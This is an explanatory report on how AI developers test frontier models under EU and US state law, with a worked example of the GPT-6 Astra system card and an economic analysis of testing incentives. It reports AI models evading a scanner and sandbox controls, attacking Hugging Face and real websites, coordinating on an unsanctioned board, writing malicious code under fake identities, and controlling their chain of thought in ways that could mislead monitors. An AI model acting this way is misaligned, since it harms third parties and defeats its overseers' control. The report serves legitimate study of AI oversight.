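# Reputation, markets and lawsuits as governance of AI: how companies test AI systems without legal mandates

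## What does the law require AI developers to test, and what is left to them?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and often after it. They check whether a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it slips out of its operators' control. Many publish the results, and some let outsiders repeat some of the tests. No US federal statute requires them to do any of this, and existing state and European laws leave most choices about testing to the companies. The strictest duties in these new laws fall on *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. What a company does beyond the law depends largely on how other people might react. Customers may refuse to buy, employees may leave, and investors, insurers and courts can make carelessness expensive.

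### The vocabulary of testing

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In a simple evaluation, a tester might give a model 300 questions about handling dangerous viruses and compare its score with that of trained virologists. *Red teaming* is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. For example, a chemist might spend a week trying to get nerve-agent recipes from a chatbot that should refuse to provide them. The results of red teaming depend heavily on who does it and how long they have, unlike a quiz score, which is roughly the same whoever runs the quiz.

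Developers record this work in two kinds of document. A *system card*, published with a model, reports the model's tests, limits and safeguards. It might give the virology score and describe the filters the company added in response. A *safety framework*, written earlier, is a policy on which test results require which safeguards, or a halt. It might require the company to keep any model that can beat the virologists in-house until filters block such questions.

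A *third-party assessment* is testing or review by a body outside the developer, on agreed terms of access. For example, a research group might get ten days with an unreleased model and write up what it found. An *audit* is narrower. The outside body checks whether a company meets a stated standard and gives a formal opinion. An auditor might check that the company ran every test in its framework and sign a statement saying so. A company can pass such an audit even if its framework is weak, while the research group may learn a good deal about the model but nothing about the company's compliance.

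### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the most demanding of the laws in force. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. The Commission's AI Office handles enforcement, which began on 2 August 2026 according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

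The Act requires every provider to document certain information for regulators and for companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. It requires testing only for the most advanced models, those that may pose "systemic risks". Their providers must address risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's list of these risks includes offensive hacking, models that escape human control, manipulation that harms people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Article 55 requires model evaluation and adversarial testing (red teaming) as part of addressing these risks.

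The EU AI Act makes testing a binding duty but does not list the tests. The details come from a voluntary Code of Practice. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Most of the relevant providers have signed the code and use it to meet their duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

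The AI Office can request information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explained in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with €10 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €300 million. The Commission intends to start with its "first tool of choice", which it calls technical compliance dialogues, where it talks with providers about how they assess and reduce risk.

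### California, New York and Illinois

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), companies write their own rules and the state enforces them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

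Such a company must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using a model inside the company. With each new model, the company must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. This report can take the form of a system card. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses.

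"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also result from one of three things: expert-level help from the model with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

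The act requires less testing than it might seem to. The operative section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, does not contain the word "test". It requires the company to "assess" its risks, and a desk study might conceivably count. The company also decides what goes into its framework. If it promises a certain test before every release and then skips it, it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, under the penalty clause in Counsel Stack's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), but skipping a test it never promised is not a violation. The company may also rewrite the framework, so long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Its lawyers will probably advise it to promise less. The act partly counters this by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except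 those made reasonably and in good faith.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law, including many of its definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). As of early December 2026, it binds no one. The statute's text, published by the New York State Senate as *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is stricter in a few ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Repeat violations can carry penalties of up to $3 million each. A new office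 in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules. The act still prescribes no particular test, and it gives private citizens no right to sue over violations.

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither California nor New York requires audits, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The Illinois framework and audit obligations begin on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

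An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from tying the auditor's fee to the outcome. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements. Because the report assesses the company's conduct, an auditor could find that a company had substantially complied even if its framework contained only easy tests, provided the company had run them.

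### The missing federal statute

Congress has enacted nothing comparable. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Three bills on frontier models were pending in early December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The White House relies on a September 2026 accord with six companies, but announced no mechanism for enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

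Hashim and colleagues also describe government approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach. Such approval may matter in practice, but no testing statute backs it.

### Four kinds of duty

A law on testing can demand four different things, which public debate tends to confuse. In the virology quiz example, a legislature can require a company to publish a policy on biological risk. It can require the company to test for that risk but let it choose the test. It can prescribe the quiz itself, with the same 300 questions under the same conditions for every developer. Or it can set a pass mark and keep any model that fails off the market.

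| Law | Publish a safety policy | Run some test | Run a specified test | Pass it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | No | Yes, for the most advanced models | No | No fixed mark; the AI Office can order fixes or withdrawal |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Yes | An assessment of the developer's own design | No | Only limits in the developer's own framework |
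| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | As in California | No | As in California |
| Illinois act (main duties from January 2028) | Yes | As in California, with a yearly compliance audit | No | As in California |
| US federal statute | None | None | None | None |

No law in the table specifies a test. A pass mark exists only where a company has set one, or where the AI Office decides after release that a model is too risky to stay on the European market.

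Two developers could test their models very differently under the California act. One might give outside virologists a month to work through realistic laboratory problems with a version of its model that no longer refuses requests. The other might run a multiple-choice quiz overnight. Both would comply with the wording of the statute if each described its method in its framework, followed it, and summarised the result in a system card. The developer chooses the questions, how much effort goes into drawing out the model's full ability, and what score counts as dangerous. Although the law applies, the content of the testing is voluntary for most practical purposes.

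The three state acts do not require developers to test for smaller harms, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice or encouraging a suicidal user, because such cases fall far short of 50 casualties in one incident. The European list is wider, since it includes manipulation and fundamental rights, but it too concerns large-scale harm.

*Required Evaluations* (2024), by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, gives some idea of why legislators have held back. Opponents of compulsory evaluation argued that there were no settled standards and that evaluations were expensive. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Supporters replied that this was small compared with the cost of development, and NTIA thought that required independent evaluations, where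 warranted, would provide a check on false claims and risky AI.

The cost objection is weak for the companies that the state laws single out, since even $900,000 is less than 0.2 percent of $500 million in revenue. The objection about standards is stronger. When a legislature writes a test into statute, the test's flaws become part of the law, and a quiz that distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones this year may fail to do so next year.

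### De facto governance

Because the law leaves so much open, other people's demands shape what developers do. *De facto governance* means rules of conduct that arise from what others will buy, fund, insure, praise or sue over. A hospital sets such a rule when it won't sign a contract until it has seen a model's error rates. So does an insurer that wants red-teaming records before it quotes a price, or a court that finds that a reasonable company would have run a certain test. These rules can influence a developer more than a $1 million penalty if enough revenue depends on them, but a buyer's rule can disappear as soon as the buyer stops caring about it.

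California's and New York's statutes rely on the industry's de facto rules for much of their content. In SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, and New York's legislature adopted nearly the same sentence. Both acts require a developer's framework to cover how it incorporates industry-consensus best practices. If common practice becomes more careful or more careless, what counts as compliance may well change with it.

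Lawyers also use the phrase for binding law that has effects beyond the states that passed it, rather than for a customer's demand that no statute requires. Davis Wright Tremaine, for example, describes the three state laws together as "a de facto national compliance standard", because developers will operate their models in those states and nationwide.

People disagreed early on about how much the non-legal pressures could achieve. In comments to NTIA, Protofect saw few incentives for external audits "unless required by law or demanded by their clients or partners", and Farley thought that market incentives probably favour lax audits, if they have any effect. OpenAI disagreed and argued that voluntary commitments should be enough on matters such as pre-deployment testing. These are opinions, at least one from a company with an obvious stake in the answer, and they predate every law in the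 table.

### Timeline

- July 2023: White House voluntary AI commitments
- August 2024: EU AI Act enters into force
- August 2025: EU duties for general-purpose models begin
- September 2025: California SB 53 signed
- March 2026: Final New York RAISE Act signed
- July 2026: Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act signed
- August 2026: EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin
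- September 2026: White House accord with six companies

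## How do companies test AI systems when no law tells them how?

No law prescribes a test, so frontier developers have built their own, broadly similar procedures. A company measures a model's abilities during training, tries to make it misbehave, tests the safeguards, gives some outsiders access, decides whether to release the model, publishes a system card, and then monitors how the model behaves once customers are using it. Companies that only buy AI run fewer tests, mostly to check whether the product works.

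### From training to release

Developers test a model while they are still training it, using saved snapshots called *checkpoints* to see how its abilities are growing. The tasks have become much harder in a few years. A 2024 review by Convergence Analysis described an early exercise in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave 12 tasks to four AI *agents*, meaning models set up to work on their own. All four found a password stored on a computer, but none managed to trick a university student into revealing login details. Testers now ask models to break into current web browsers.

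The company compares the scores with thresholds it has chosen in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls its thresholds "High" and "Critical". If a model reaches High in a field such as biology or hacking, OpenAI must not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model, so a bad result can hold up training. In August 2026, early tests suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave this as one of two reasons for tighter research controls. The company also paused some training for two weeks, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*.

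Red teamers look for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to provide help it should refuse. People still do some of this work, but developers also use other AI models to attack, since a program can try thousands of variations overnight. When an attack succeeds, the developer can train the model to resist it or add a *classifier*, a smaller program that scans the conversation and blocks dangerous answers. The developer then repeats the old attacks on the new version to check that the fix works.

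Tests of ability and tests of safeguards need different versions of the model. Testers often use a *helpful-only* version, which the company has trained not to refuse, to learn how much the model could help a would-be poisoner. They use the version customers will get, with its filters on, to learn whether the safeguards would stop that person. A company may accept a worrying result from the helpful-only version if it trusts the safeguards on the customer version. Anthropic judged that its Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It made this judgment "with some uncertainty" and released the model with the same biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.

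Outside testers come in towards the end. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists reasons for inviting them, which include checking the company's claims, catching its blind spots and building trust. They rarely get long. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that companies and testers had disclosed:

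- Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025): METR did most of its work in one week.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025): the UK's AI Security Institute got access seven days before launch.
- GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025): METR had two weeks.
- GPT-5.5 (April 2026): SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had eight days.

A week is enough to run tests the evaluator has already prepared, but it leaves little time to investigate a strange result and even less for the developer to retrain the model in response.

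The terms of access matter as much as the time. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access to the final GPT-5.6 Sol model, to a version without safeguards, and to the raw *chain of thought*, the notes a model writes before it answers. Other terms affect how independent an assessor can be. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published, as METR (2026) stated at the top of its post.

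Some outside testing is no longer tied to a model's release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models to assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work as embedded assessors in a secure environment on site. The protocols cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic was also expanding its outside testing, amid doubts about the science and the field's independence.

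Companies decide for themselves whether to release a model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside testers supply evidence but have no vote. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, according to the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026).

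Developers also have to decide when their own staff may use a model, often well before the public can. Internal use is risky because a coding agent inside an AI company can reach valuable systems. OpenAI paused internal use of one new model after several incidents. In one, the model took a series of steps to get around a scanner and wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing so. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI began to monitor whole sequences of actions. It also turned such incidents into new evaluations.

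The company writes the system card and decides what to leave out. The card appears too late for a bad result to change the release, but the result gives customers, journalists and regulators something specific to question. OpenAI keeps a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the models that California's law and the EU AI Act cover.

After a company releases a model, software scans conversations for misuse, and staff can restrict or ban an account. If monitoring reveals a new kind of attack, the company can tighten its filters within days, which is much faster than retraining the model.

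### A worked example: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out with the model on 3 September. It covers several hundred test results on topics from medical advice to hacking. The biology and hacking tests mattered most for the safety framework.

In one biology test, Astra answered 322 questions from SecureBio about virology experiments that had gone wrong. For each question, the model had to select every true statement from a list of four to ten, with no partial credit. Thirty-six virologists had averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI set its threshold at 31 percent, its estimate of an 80th-percentile expert's score, and Astra scored 55.78 percent.

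Refusals make such scores harder to interpret. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33 percent, well under the threshold of 80. But it had declined to answer many of the questions, and a refusal does not show that the model lacks the knowledge. OpenAI therefore recalculated the score with every refusal counted as a correct answer, which raised it to 90 percent, above the threshold. This method is the cautious choice because it can only overstate the danger.

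On that basis, Astra exceeded the thresholds in three of four laboratory tests, and OpenAI treated it as High for biology. Astra stayed below the thresholds in four harder tests meant to detect Critical ability, such as predicting how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of other mammals. The thresholds for these harder tests are rougher. OpenAI called it "difficult" to set them for three of the four, and drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

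Two days before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. In testing, OpenAI's experts gave it a widely used browser and an operating system to attack, along with the source code and up to 64 helper agents. The experts could step in for safety but could not offer hints. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the browser's official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

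The outside evaluators tested different things, with different kinds of access:

| Evaluator | What it tested | Access | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Whether Astra attacks systems outside its task | Simulated networks; chain of thought | Attacks in 60 of 499 runs; 2 of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Three days, two of them with fast access and visible chain of thought | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
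| SecureBio | Biology skills and biological safeguards | Pre-release, helpful-only and safeguarded versions | Its highest scores yet on two virology tests; safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they should refuse |
| Irregular, a security company | Hacking | Sealed test environments | Solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Gray Swan, a red-teaming company | Hidden instructions in web pages and files | Version with safeguards | An attack succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
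| Four private red-teaming organisations | Jailbreaks | Test interface showing which safeguard blocked an attack | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria |

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although OpenAI's own team had seen Astra break into a hardened operating system. Outside testers with less time or computing power may well underestimate a model. The case for calling Astra Critical would have been weaker if it had rested on Irregular's results alone.

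The outside tests of Astra's behaviour were less reassuring than OpenAI's own. OpenAI gave Astra nearly impossible hacking exercises and left a tempting shortcut on a machine the model had no permission to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted the shortcut in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. The UK institute tested Astra in a scenario where a simulated internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. In that test, Astra sometimes wrote malicious code for an unrelated software project and created fake identities to get it accepted.

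Neither result establishes how Astra would act outside a test. Its chain of thought often included remarks that the situation might be a simulation, and the institute could not tell how much this affected Astra's actions. Apollo found such remarks in 50.6 percent of samples at the model's highest effort setting. Because of these remarks and the short testing window, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way.

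In response to the Critical rating, OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints, monitored all internal work in which the model used tools, and paused workloads that did not comply. It also reserved the most sensitive hacking abilities for vetted users. OpenAI changed less in response to its finding that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When told to write its chain of thought in an odd way, such as in alternating capitals, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that much control over its chain of thought could also use it to mislead whoever reads it. OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it respected restrictions better than the older model did. The company promised not to accept further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit", but gave no figure.

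OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system and the details of the attacks because some systems might still be vulnerable. It shared its bioweapon scenarios only with selected outside experts. The public section on safeguards summarises a longer internal report, which the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership used when they approved the release. These omissions are easy to defend because a full account would help attackers, but they also prevent readers from checking the argument the release was based on.

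Companies can also revise a card after publishing it. OpenAI revised this one on three dates in September 2026, once to correct health scores that a misconfigured evaluation had distorted.

### When testing itself does harm

To measure the most that a model can do, testers have to switch off some of its safeguards, because they can't learn how well a model can hack, for example, if it refuses to try. Switching off these safeguards makes the test itself dangerous.

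In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards when its models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The company traced the incident to very difficult exercises in ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. In a brief independent investigation published in August 2026, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. California sued OpenAI over the incident in November.

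OpenAI also described an outside test in which models had to find hidden information in a simulated network. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. A model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed evaluations in which models reached real organisations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

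These accidents suggest that more testing is not always safer. Hugging Face and the owner of the website had not agreed to take part in the tests. A developer that tests dangerous abilities in a poorly contained environment exposes outsiders to a risk that a competitor that skipped such tests would not have created, at least until it released its untested model.

### Release reviews and safety cases

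OpenAI rebuilt much of its procedure after the Hugging Face incident. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release to the public. The company requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, models train in *sandboxes* (sealed computing environments) without live internet access. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. During use by staff, OpenAI tests the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developer and users intend, and closely monitors its work. At public release, the company adds protection against misuse by large numbers of customers.

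This is expensive. The added monitoring raises computing needs during development by 20 percent, as eWeek reported.

OpenAI also wants to make the reasoning behind its decisions explicit. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case* of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI defines safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk".

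Unlike a list of test scores, a safety case has to connect the scores to a conclusion. A company claiming that a model cannot escape its sandbox would set out the network's design, the results of attempted escapes, and how long it takes to shut the model down. A reviewer could then object that the people who attempted the escapes were worse hackers than the model, a gap that is easy to miss in a table of scores.

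OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new level of ability brings surprises. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents.

### Voluntary testing by governments

Governments test frontier models too, mostly by invitation. According to Convergence Analysis, developing and running evaluations of advanced AI was one of the three original core functions of Britain's AI Security Institute, first called the AI Safety Institute. Its work on Astra shows how a government evaluator can add to a company's own tests. The institute had seen models attack real open-source software projects, so it wrote a new test for that behaviour, which OpenAI's tests had not brought out in the same way. It also checked whether Astra would sabotage AI safety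 research unprompted, and found no instance of this.

The United States has a counterpart in the Commerce Department, founded as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

The US government added a framework for testing AI models' hacking ability in August 2026. President Trump had called for it in an executive order on 2 June, and the White House finished it by the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The tests are meant to measure what a model could do in a cyberattack before it is widely released. Developers may decline to take part, and officials were still discussing the next steps when the framework was finished.

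Formally, the developer decides what, if anything, to change after a bad result in a government test. In practice, a company might hesitate to release a model after officials told it the model was dangerous, particularly if it hoped to sell to the same government. Government testers can also use classified knowledge of real attacks and weapons, which most private evaluators lack.

### Companies that buy or build on AI

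A bank or hospital that uses someone else's model wants to know whether it will do a particular job. It can't inspect the model's training and has little reason to repeat the virology tests. Instead, it usually runs an *acceptance test*, a trial against requirements it set in advance. An insurer might run 2,000 old claims through a new system, compare the results with its staff's decisions, and refuse to pay if the system gets more than 3 percent wrong. The manager who controls the budget normally decides, and a bad result can end the purchase or limit the system to writing drafts that a person checks.

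Some large customers start before release. Anthropic gave customers early access to Claude Fable 5, and they ran their own tests on it.

Buyers need to test the whole system, because the model is only one part of it. For the Astra card, OpenAI tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated office work and measured how often they caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 18.8 percent without instructions on when to ask the user for approval, and 8.0 percent with them. A company that replaced those instructions with its own could get quite different behaviour from the same model.

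Safeguards can also make a buyer's test unreliable. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, this happened with every prompt. A buyer whose work involves security or biology could have the same problem and unknowingly test the less capable model.

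*Bias checks* compare how a system treats different groups of people. Suppose hiring software advances 50 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants to an interview. The women's rate is 70 percent of the men's. Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, any ratio below 80 percent is a warning sign. Such a ratio gives the employer reason to find out what the software relies on, though it does not prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in relevant experience. The employer might then drop a criterion, retrain the system or stop using it.

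A *vendor assessment* covers what the buyer cannot test for itself. The purchasing or security department asks the supplier which evaluations it ran, what data it keeps, how it reports incidents and who pays for mistakes. A system card covers some of this, but the buyer also needs details about the specific product. For example, OpenAI applies its new monitoring for misaligned behaviour to Astra on only some interfaces, so two customers using the same model may have different protection, which a buyer that read only the headline claims would probably miss.

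### Which tests protect whom?

A company would run some of these tests even if it cared only about its customers, because they are part of making a product that works. Others mainly protect people who will never use the product.

| Test | Main purpose | Who suffers first if the system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | Working product | The user |
| Acceptance test on old cases | Working product | The buyer |
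| Unauthorised purchases, deleted files | Working product | The buyer |
| Hidden instructions in web pages and files | Working product | The buyer, then people whose data it holds |
| Bias in hiring or lending | Protecting outsiders | Applicants |
| Help with biological weapons | Protecting outsiders | The public |
| Help with hacking | Protecting outsiders | The owners of the systems under attack |
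| Attacks on systems outside the task | Protecting outsiders | Third parties such as Hugging Face |

Some cases are hard to sort. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager harms its own user, but the teenager may not be the one paying for it, and a parent can't easily see the failure before buying. Jailbreak tests serve both purposes, because the same filter might stop a customer's employee from extracting confidential data and a stranger from getting help with a pathogen.

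Buyers' own tests mostly cover the first four rows. An insurer will notice when a model misreads claims, but it has no reason to check whether the same model can help someone grow a virus, because checking would not improve its claims system. Nearly all testing for that kind of harm is done by the developer and the outside testers it gives access to.

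## When does testing pay for the company that does it?

A developer that tests whether its model could help someone grow a virus is paying for protection that most of its customers will never notice. Economists studied this kind of choice long before AI, using examples such as power stations and washing machines. Their models assume that companies care only about profit. This assumption is unfair to some developers, but it helps separate precautions that pay for themselves from those that depend on goodwill.

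### A decision rule

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models accidents that a company can make less likely by taking more care. For society as a whole, the best amount of care minimises the cost of care plus the expected loss, which is the chance of an accident times the damage it would do. A company that follows its own interest makes the same calculation but counts only the losses it would itself have to pay for.

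Applied to a single test, this gives a simple rule. The company gains from testing if

*fall in the chance of failure × the company's own loss > cost of testing and delay*

Suppose a test costs a company $40 million: $10 million for staff, computing and outside experts, and $30 million in revenue lost by delaying the release. Running the test and fixing the problems it reveals would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. An accident would cost the company $3 billion, mainly in lost customers. It would also cause $20 billion of *external harm*, which falls on people other than the company and its customers and which the company does not pay for.

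The company would gain 1 percent of $3 billion, or $30 million, from testing. That is less than testing costs, so it doesn't test. Society would gain 1 percent of $23 billion, or $230 million, which is almost six times the cost. If the courts would make the company pay for $5 billion of the harm to others, its own loss would rise to $8 billion and its gain from testing to $80 million, so it would test.

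| Situation | Loss that counts | Gain from testing | Worth $40 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability for external harm | $3 billion | $30 million | No |
| Liability for $5 billion of it | $8 billion | $80 million | Yes |
| Same liability, but the company can lose only $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $35 million | No |
| Society as a whole | $23 billion | $230 million | Yes |

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe the same gap in AI investment, where a company's calculation of expected return leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately includes it. They also point out that companies can misjudge their own risks during a boom by underestimating how uncertain the outcome is or how much that uncertainty should worry them. Such a company might skip a test that would have paid for itself.

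Nobody can measure a new kind of model's chance of failure this precisely. If a manager keen to launch estimates that testing would lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points instead of 1, the gain falls to $16 million, even with an $8 billion loss at stake. The rule is more useful for showing whether a pressure encourages or discourages testing than for predicting what a particular company will do.

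### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

In the third row of the table, the company faces the same liability as in the second but does not test, because it could not pay the full amount. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment proof". In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, since either would take everything. For the same reason, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

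The problem is milder under some legal rules. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it fell below the *standard of care*, the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable company. Suppose courts consider the $40 million test part of that standard. By running it, the company makes an accident less likely and also escapes liability for any accident that still happens. Without a limit on assets, its expected loss falls from $160 million (2 percent of $8 billion) to $30 million (1 percent of $3 billion), a gain of $130 million, compared with $80 million under strict liability. With the limit of $3.5 billion, the gain is $40 million, compared with $35 million under strict liability, and equals the cost of the test.

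Shavell considered several remedies. A legislature can extend liability to a parent company with more assets, or regulate safety directly. It can also require insurance, so that the company pays a premium based on all the harm it might cause. This works well if the insurer can see how careful the company is and charge accordingly. If it can't, compulsory insurance may make the company less careful, because a fully insured company has less to lose from an accident. A minimum level of assets would exclude companies that cannot pay for a disaster, but Shavell (2005) noted in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that it may also exclude some that ought to be in business. A small AI developer could be able to pay for the harm it is likely to do on average and still fail a test based on the worst case.

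### Hidden quality and the price of a good name

How much a company itself loses from an accident depends heavily on whether its customers leave. But customers can punish carelessness only if they find out about it. The economist George Akerlof described the underlying problem in his 1970 article "The Market for 'Lemons'". For example, a careful product might cost 110 to make and be worth 120 to buyers, while a careless one costs 60 and is worth 70. If buyers can't tell them apart and expect half to be careless, they will pay no more than 95. Careful sellers lose money at that price and leave, after which buyers expect only careless products and pay at most 70. The careful product disappears from the market, even though buyers would have paid enough to cover its cost if they could have recognized it.

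The prospect of repeat business can give a company a reason to be honest. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep a seller honest. They assumed that no court would enforce a promise about quality and that managers placed no value on honesty. They also assumed that if a company cheated one customer, all the others would know by their next purchase. Even with customers this well informed, the threat failed in an ordinary competitive market, because competition pushes the price down to the cost of production and a company that makes no profit from its customers loses nothing when they leave.

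Customers therefore have to pay more than the careful product costs to make. Klein and Leffler compared this premium to "protection money". In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, Shapiro (1983) derived how large the premium must be. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), covered quality that buyers sometimes fail to observe.

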